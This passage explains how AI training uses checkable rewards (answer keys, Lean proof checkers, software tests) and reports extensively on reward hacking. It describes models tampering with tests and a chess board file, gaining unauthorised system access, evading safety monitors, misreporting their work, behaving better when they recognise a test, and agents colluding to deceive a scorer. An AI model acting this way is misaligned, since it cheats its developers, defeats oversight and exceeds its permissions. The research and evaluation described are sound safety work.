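To counter the self-praise, the Qwen team checked some predictions with programs, which praise could not influence. The reward used the judge's scores and the programs' results in a ratio of nine to one. The team also gave the judge only the predicted output, without the model's reasoning, and told it to require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable.

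They had also tried simpler rewards. In one, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real computer. The model barely learned from this, because the judge often rejected predictions almost identical to the real output.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, graded answers to questions about images against individual criteria and used rules to check some of them. If a criterion concerned a specific value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracted that value from the answer and a program compared it with the correct one. The language model could not see the correct value, which prevented it from copying that value. A judge marked the remaining criteria. An answer that failed an essential criterion got no reward, however well it did on the others.

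This raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training on the final answer alone, depending on the training data. The researchers also tested the grader on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers. It wrongly gave credit to 18.0% of those designed to fool it, compared with 21.2% without the program and 22.4% when the language model could see the correct values. All three versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so a routine accuracy test would not have shown which was easiest to exploit. Programs could check only about 61% of the criteria in the grader's training data, and the rest depended on a judge's opinion.

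## Answer keys and proof checkers

On some tasks, a program can do all the grading. An answer matcher compares a model's final result with a stored one. A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. Neither relies on opinion, so both are more like the score of a Go game than ratings or judges are.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

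A Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this observation into a rule of thumb. According to his "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
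2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A developer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The verdict ranks solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

The result of a Go game meets the first four criteria. Like most AI benchmarks, it fails the fifth, which calls for a graded score, but Wei notes that averaging many pass-or-fail verdicts produces one. Preparation can also make a task easier to check. A grader normally has to solve a competition problem to mark an answer to it, but can mark the answer in a moment with an answer key.

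Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Easy verification also isn't always enough for a program to learn a task. A game of Nim can be scored instantly and exactly, yet the AlphaZero-style program described earlier could not learn to play it with seven heaps.

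The main objection is that checking an answer can be harder than producing it. Wei's own examples include a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. A computer can also multiply two very large primes almost instantly, but someone given only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

The problem is worse when the producer is adversarial. A reviewer has to search all of a large program to rule out a flaw that a programmer could have hidden anywhere in it. A model can cause the same difficulty without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever errors the check misses.

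One response is to make the producer supply evidence. If the producer gives the two primes along with their product, checking is quick again. A reviewer can also reject any program too tangled to follow, and can usually confirm a specific flaw easily once somebody has pointed it out. But confirming every reported flaw does not rule out others. A formal proof can rule them out, because it covers every case and its producer has to write it in steps that a program can check.

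### Training on matched answers

The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, which DeepSeek published in Nature in 2025, is the best-documented example of training on an answer key. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so a program could find it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. The developers skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples because they suspected human habits of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

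During training, the model began to write much longer solutions, check its own work and try alternative approaches. Choosing the most common answer from several attempts raised its final AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%.

The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning both because of the reward hacking mentioned earlier and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. An answer key doesn't need updating, because the correct answer to a question stays the same as the policy changes.

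But the reward covered only part of what the developers wanted. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

A matcher can also reward a right answer that came from wrong reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. GRPO would make every step of that solution more likely, including the crossing-out. The same method gives a wrong answer on most fractions, so varied questions should discourage it, but they cannot remove every such error. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and approve proofs with obvious flaws.

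Other errors come from how the matcher finds and compares answers. A matcher that takes the last number in a reply as the answer would extract 3 from "the answer is 12, provided that *n* is at least 3". A looser matcher might search the whole reply for the correct number, but it would accept a list of every number from 1 to 100. The strict matcher is usually safer for training because, as in the arithmetic experiments described earlier, a model can adapt when correct answers are rejected but may learn to exploit a matcher that accepts wrong ones.

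An answer key is also useless for proof tasks. "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" has no final answer to match, because the question already contains the conclusion.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while working at Microsoft. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks every proof before Lean accepts it. Users can build on a shared library called mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) reports that mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

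In a presentation, de Moura compares writing a proof to playing a game. The board shows the known facts and the goal, which is the statement still to prove. Each move, called a tactic, changes the board. One of his examples is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd, where *n* counts as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some natural number *k*. A proof can take three moves:

1. Use the fact that *n* is odd to introduce a *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1.
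2. Propose 2*k*² + 2*k* as the number that shows *n*² to be odd. The goal becomes (2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1.
3. Run an algebra routine, which expands both sides to 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1. No goals remain, so the proof is finished.

If the second move had used 2*k*² + *k* instead, the new goal would be false for every *k* except 0, and no legal move could complete the proof.

People used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and took 11 days.

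Checking a proof that long is no longer trivial. Anthropic asked a blogger who writes about mathematics in Lean to examine the code. He recalls in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory, and he could complete the check only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof still took much less work than producing it.

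### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, applies AlphaZero's method to proving theorems in Lean. It needed far more formal problems than people had written, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean.

A second network suggests tactics, and a search tries sequences of them to prove or disprove each statement. Lean checks the results. The network then trains on the proofs that pass, which helps it solve harder problems in later rounds.

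Translation errors do little harm at this stage. A mistranslated problem is usually still a precise statement that is either true or false, so proving it is still good practice. Accurate translation matters more when somebody wants the answer to the original problem, so people wrote the formal statements for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Their combined 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

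Every finished game of Go has a winner, but a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the statement is false. A system that saw only very hard problems might never earn a reward. AlphaProof's large supply of problems of varying difficulty partly replaces the evenly matched opponent used in self-play.

Newer systems apply this approach to research. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem into Lean, develops a proof and has a separate checker verify every step. In some cases, it has produced a complete proof for an open research problem in about 24 hours without help.

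### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation per result as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. OpenAI had already warned in its notes on the release that some of the unformalised results "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026).

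A formal proof of the same claim could not have contained that sign error, so the episode supports the case for proof checkers. But a manuscript's Lean code may cover only part of it. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Manuscript 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem.

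### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what it should. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A careless version states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

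This mistake would waste effort, but it could not produce a misleading success, because Lean would reject any attempted proof. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a hard statement easy to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately introduced one into the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

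Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this subtraction in place of an exact equation, and as a result the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks, although the pair had the right sum for only one of 999,998 even numbers, which was 6.

A Lean expert would probably spot this error in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom, the company behind AxiomProver, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

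He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This is plausible, since a faulty definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. But a proof doesn't rule out errors that make a theorem easier to prove, and training would reinforce those errors if a model were rewarded for proving statements it had written itself. AlphaProof avoided this incentive because the network that searched for proofs did not choose how to translate the problems.

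Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. If Lean rejects a step, an AI translator can replace it with a different argument that Lean accepts. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The difference matters to someone who wants to learn from the written argument, or to a developer who uses Lean's verdict to reward written proofs, but not to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

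Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary papers. *Formal Papers*, Google DeepMind's collection of AI-formalised research, warns that people still need to check whether its formal statements match the originals.

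### Bugs in the checker

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. The most serious kind lets it accept a proof of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a model that found such a bug during training could pass off any statement as proved and earn full marks on every problem.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, then keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker.

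*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel had skipped a check on a definition's unused parameters. The false proof exploited both this bug and an unrelated one in a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving the report. A few days earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

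Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts the value of a second checker. He knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. But two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. A second checker therefore offers real protection, though less against someone looking for a pair of bugs that work together.

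A stronger defence is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building one, which mathematicians then used to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is reassuring, but agents that write ordinary proofs are under less pressure to find such bugs than a policy trained for millions of attempts on problems it cannot solve.

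### Correct theorems that nobody needs

A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is interesting. Lean accepts a valid proof that 1,000,001 + 1,000,001 = 2,000,002, just as it would accept one of Fermat's Last Theorem. A system rewarded for each new theorem could produce such sums forever. Larger rewards for difficult theorems would discourage easy sums but still reward obscure puzzles that teach mathematicians nothing.

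AlphaProof and OpenAI's model largely avoided this problem because they worked on questions that people had already judged worth answering. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, raise a similar concern about calls to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. They support a careful, coordinated effort, but think a poor one would probably "do lasting damage".

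### Grading proofs in ordinary language

More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean code, and mathematicians still write most proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek used a learned grader to train a model on such proofs, though it had avoided that kind of grader when training DeepSeek-R1 to reason.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a language model, called the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. The verifier earned a higher reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

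The verifier could get this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and whether they justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained just as accurate.

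The model that writes the proofs, DeepSeekMath-V2, also has to grade its own work. Provided that it follows the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the model gives itself and *m* is the meta-verifier's mark for the self-assessment. If the model writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect, it gets 0. If it accurately describes the flaws, it gets up to 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so admitting a mistake pays something but fixing it pays more.

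As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. For each new proof, the system generated many independent reports and had the meta-verifier check the faults they listed. A proof with enough confirmed faults got a low score, and one with no confirmed faults got a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling. The researchers found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

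Other models assign these labels by reading the proof, whereas the rules of Go determine the result of each new game. If those models consistently miss a certain kind of error, the process labels the faulty proofs as perfect and trains the next verifier to accept them.

The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked its proofs. For each problem, it started with 64 candidate proofs and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed 64 separate checks. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

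As with the repeated grading described earlier, the value of 64 checks depends on whether their errors are independent. If they are, a flaw that the verifier detects only 10% of the time would survive all 64 about once in 850 attempts. But a correct proof that the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of the time would pass all 64 checks only 27% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) also rejects a proof if any one of several checks reports an error.

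## Tests and environments that run the model's work

Programmers rarely prove that their software works. They run it on some examples and look at the results, and AI developers can turn the same check into a reward. In execution feedback, a computer runs the model's code, and the reward depends on what the code does. A typical attempt has four steps:

1. The model receives a task, such as writing a function or fixing a bug, and produces some code.
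2. The training system runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps mistakes away from other systems.
3. A set of tests gives the code various inputs and compares each output with the expected one.
4. The model earns 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.

A model can also work as an agent, reading files, running commands and reacting to the results over many steps before it gets a grade. The task, files, tools and scoring program form a training environment.

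In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls passing such tests a proxy for working code. Test results don't depend on anyone's taste, since the same code normally gives the same output for the same input, but somebody has to choose the inputs.

### A sorting function that passes its tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, with these four tests:

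| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [5, 4] | [4, 5] |
| [7] | [7] |
| [] | [] |

The model submits this:

```python
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))
```

In Python, `set` removes repeated values and `sorted` puts the rest in order. The function passes all four tests and earns the full reward because none of the tests contains a repeated number, but it wrongly turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2].

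Adding [2, 1, 2] to the tests would catch this mistake. But no finite, fixed set of tests can catch every wrong program, because a program can store the expected answer to each test and return nonsense for all other inputs.

Random inputs are harder to memorise than fixed ones. A grader testing a sorting function doesn't need stored answers for them, since it can check that the output is in order and contains exactly the same numbers as the input. It has to check both, because a function that always returns an empty list would pass the first check.

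Random tests can still miss a fault if the inputs that trigger it are rare. If each test is a list of five random digits, about 70% of lists contain a repeat, so the faulty function fails almost at once. If the five numbers can be anything from one to a million, only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat. A thousand such tests would miss the fault 99% of the time.

### Rebuilding a program that already exists

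The problem of choosing inputs can disappear when a finished program already does exactly what the new code should do. Hobbyists use AI agents to turn the machine code sold to players of old video games back into source code, the text that programmers write. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, October 2026) explains that this work suits agents because a computer can check the result against the original game.

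In the strictest version, the hobbyist compiles the rebuilt source code into machine code and compares it with the original byte by byte. If the two match, the programs behave identically on every input, including ones nobody has tried. This comparison is about as exact as scoring a Go game and takes about as little computation.

A byte comparison is an exact test only if the goal is identical machine code. Hobbyists usually also want source code that people can read and modify, which the comparison doesn't measure. An agent could paste the original machine code into the new source as raw data and match perfectly without rebuilding anything. Most programming tasks involve writing something new, so there is no original to compare against.

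### How tests fail in training

Software tests can mislead training if they are too weak to reject wrong programs, if the task can't be solved without cheating, or if the model can alter the tests.

Weak tests sometimes do little harm. In Zhang's experiment, described earlier, a small model trained on leaky tests did almost as well on new problems as one trained on much stronger tests. Weak tests are more dangerous when a model learns a way to pass them that works on many tasks, such as storing the expected outputs.

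Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems where agents could easily do this or edit the test files. They compared several ways to detect cheating and found that extra hidden tests helped only slightly, while a language model that judged the solutions was highly effective in clear cases. That result applies to detecting cheating after the fact. If a developer used the judge's verdict as a reward, the model being trained might learn to disguise its cheating.

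Impossible tasks are worse, because cheating is the only way to earn a reward. The tests may contradict the instructions, or a required file may be missing. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at such a task, of which fifteen are honest and fail, and one passes by cheating. Under GRPO, the cheating attempt gets a credit of about +3.9 and each honest attempt gets about −0.26. An attempt that correctly reports that the task is impossible also gets −0.26, so training discourages the answer the developer would want.

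A model that can change the tests doesn't need to find a gap in them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes models that raised their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, or by obtaining an existing solution.

Even a chess result is unreliable if the model can tamper with the environment that runs the game. Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program it could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 never won fairly, but in 88% of its runs it tampered with the game environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The rules of chess were as precise as they had been for AlphaZero, but AlphaZero could affect the board only by making legal moves.

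One defence is to keep the scoring program out of the model's reach. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby data or tampering with functions that affect the evaluation. Simple changes to secure the environments cut the exploitation rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

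Securing every environment is still a lot of work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on past incidents to identify eight kinds of flaw that recur in tests of AI agents. It also presents a system that uses coding agents to search for such flaws, so developers can find them before a model does.

### How often models cheat on impossible tasks

Developers also use impossible tasks to measure a model's tendency to cheat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two such tests. One uses impossible coding problems, and the other asks the model to do something impossible on a computer desktop, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. The model should tell the user about the problem, but a model that cheats might write the missing email itself and forward that.

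*Reward Hacking*, a page of online notes on the system card, gives the rates from its charts:

| Test | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding | No extra instructions | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible desktop tasks | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible desktop tasks | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

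Mythos Preview cheated less than the older model in every case, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems when explicitly told not to.

These rates are much higher than those in ordinary work, where honest solutions usually exist. Anthropic also sampled several hundred thousand records from Mythos Preview's training. The model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shorten its task in about 0.05% of attempts, and succeeded in about 0.01%. Even successes this rare can matter in reinforcement learning, because at a rate of 0.01%, a run of 5.3 million attempts, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would produce about 530 successful shortcuts for training to reinforce.

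According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the system card for Fable 5 reports that the model gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. An honest summary helps a user who reads it, but a scoring program that only runs the tests will still reward a cheat that the model admits.

Cheating was also common in cybersecurity exercises in 2026. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks for the security company Dreadnode. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task legitimately only 26.1% of the time. Many searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. Stern instructions, with a list of forbidden methods and a threat of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under some of the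 instructions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on such tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. In one evaluation, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered a security alert, though it did no damage.

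### The Gray Swan comparison

Newer results look much better for some companies. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, as well as reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

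Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results for most of the 20 models, and the tracker adds a few more:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
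| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to those of the OpenAI models. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large for the margin of error to explain. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

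A model may also cheat less because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

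These experiments took a few days, and the writer calls them tentative. Across a wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan's rate for both models was 4.1%. Cheating rates evidently depend heavily on the scenarios. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions, so the writer first assumed the grader had flagged honest work by mistake.

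Anthropic's measurements add to the doubt. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2, a closely related model. In 43% of audit transcripts, signs inside the network suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected one of its choices. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. These figures don't measure whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

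In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Training may suppress cheating mainly on tasks the model can solve honestly. If so, a low average cheating rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how often a model will cheat on tasks at the limit of its ability, which are the tasks developers most want to train on.

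### Anthropic's review of its training environments

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of such problems in its own training. During cybersecurity tests earlier that year, its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to mistakes people made when setting up the tests, including leaving internet access open. It also suggests that faulty training environments, where models could cheat or had to cheat to succeed, contributed.

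In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic had caught the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It had apparently picked up the habit in environments that did mention one. The model also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the habits appeared, and changed the environments.

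By spring, Anthropic was creating new environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but people had to decide how to handle each flag. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing.

In April, Anthropic therefore froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Its engineers rebuilt the software, the owners of each environment tested and repaired their own, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The faults included reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, so the share that a model could exploit was probably smaller.

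Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. A developer who relies on people to confirm each automated warning can therefore lose some of the monitors' protection.

Training that penalises every action a monitor flags may also teach the model to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the action. Anthropic says a classifier now watches its riskier training environments, and that it modified the classifier so as not to encourage evasion.

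### Training on 80 hackable environments

To find out what would happen without these precautions, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own faulty environments. In some of them, a model had already cheated during a real training run, and reviewers had judged the others exploitable.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. In simulations, it attacked systems outside its assigned task, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The model seems to have learned a general tendency to do whatever produced a high score, so the environments did not have to teach each of these actions separately.

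Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before the extra training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. Since the earlier version differed only in lacking that training, its better behavior is strong evidence that training on the faulty environments caused the change.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how much cheating it takes to cause misbehaviour. All 80 environments were exploitable, whereas a normal training mix contains mostly sound ones. The simulations also used another language model to imitate computer systems, and a model might act differently on real ones. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training explains all of its models' misbehaviour.

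The company also found that adding alignment training environments, which aim to teach good conduct instead of a technical skill, substantially reduced both reward hacking and the pursuit of reward for its own sake. This suggests that a developer doesn't need perfect tests to avoid the worst effects. But good behaviour then depends on the rewards in those environments, which are harder to define than passing a test.

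### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research use the term "reward-seeking" for choosing actions according to what the model believes the grader rewards. A model can cheat without reward-seeking, because it may have learned a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests. A model that never cheats may still be reward-seeking if it behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour.

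In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, for example, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a model from late in a training run for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

Such reasoning isn't always visible, so the researchers devised a test that looks only at behaviour. It uses two ways of writing the same Python code, a list comprehension and a for-loop. They make two copies of a model and train each on invented articles, papers and textbook passages:

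- The first copy learns that graders reward comprehensions, while users prefer loops.
- The second copy learns that graders reward loops, while users prefer comprehensions.

Both copies then do the same programming tasks. The grader gap is

$$\text{grader gap} = c_1 - c_2$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the percentages of comprehensions that the first and second copies write, relative to loops. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users instead has a negative gap. One that simply likes comprehensions writes them equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero.

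The researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in place of the user. They ran it on several versions of o3 saved during a training run that targeted capability and included no safety training. The grader gap grew during the run, but the gap stayed near zero when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader. Training had apparently made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

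The same method works for honesty. In one scenario, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
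|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more often than the earlier one when it expected a reward for honesty. An ordinary honesty test in which the model had that expectation would therefore have suggested that training had made it more trustworthy.

To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues used models with known tendencies. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the one it had been trained to please. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's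 impression that it had learned reward hacking less deeply.

The 33-point gap in the unmodified model shows that a model can favour graders without being deliberately trained to reward hack. The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they don't show how strongly the released model sought rewards.

Reward-seeking is harmless in Go, where pursuing the score is the same as pursuing a win. In programming, the two differ whenever the tests accept something the developer would reject. A reward-seeking model can then exploit a new grader as soon as it infers what that grader rewards, without having discovered the exploit many times in training. Højmark and colleagues add that even a perfect grader would not remove the risk, because the model might behave differently where it expected no grading.

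### Agents that share tricks

Agents that work together could learn tricks from one another without any change to their underlying models. Training seldom reinforces a trick that a model rarely finds, but in a team, the other agents may be able to copy a trick that one agent finds only once. A developer may therefore need to keep agents from seeing one another's attempts.

That isolation can fail. Faisal reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

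## Self-play for language models without an outside winner

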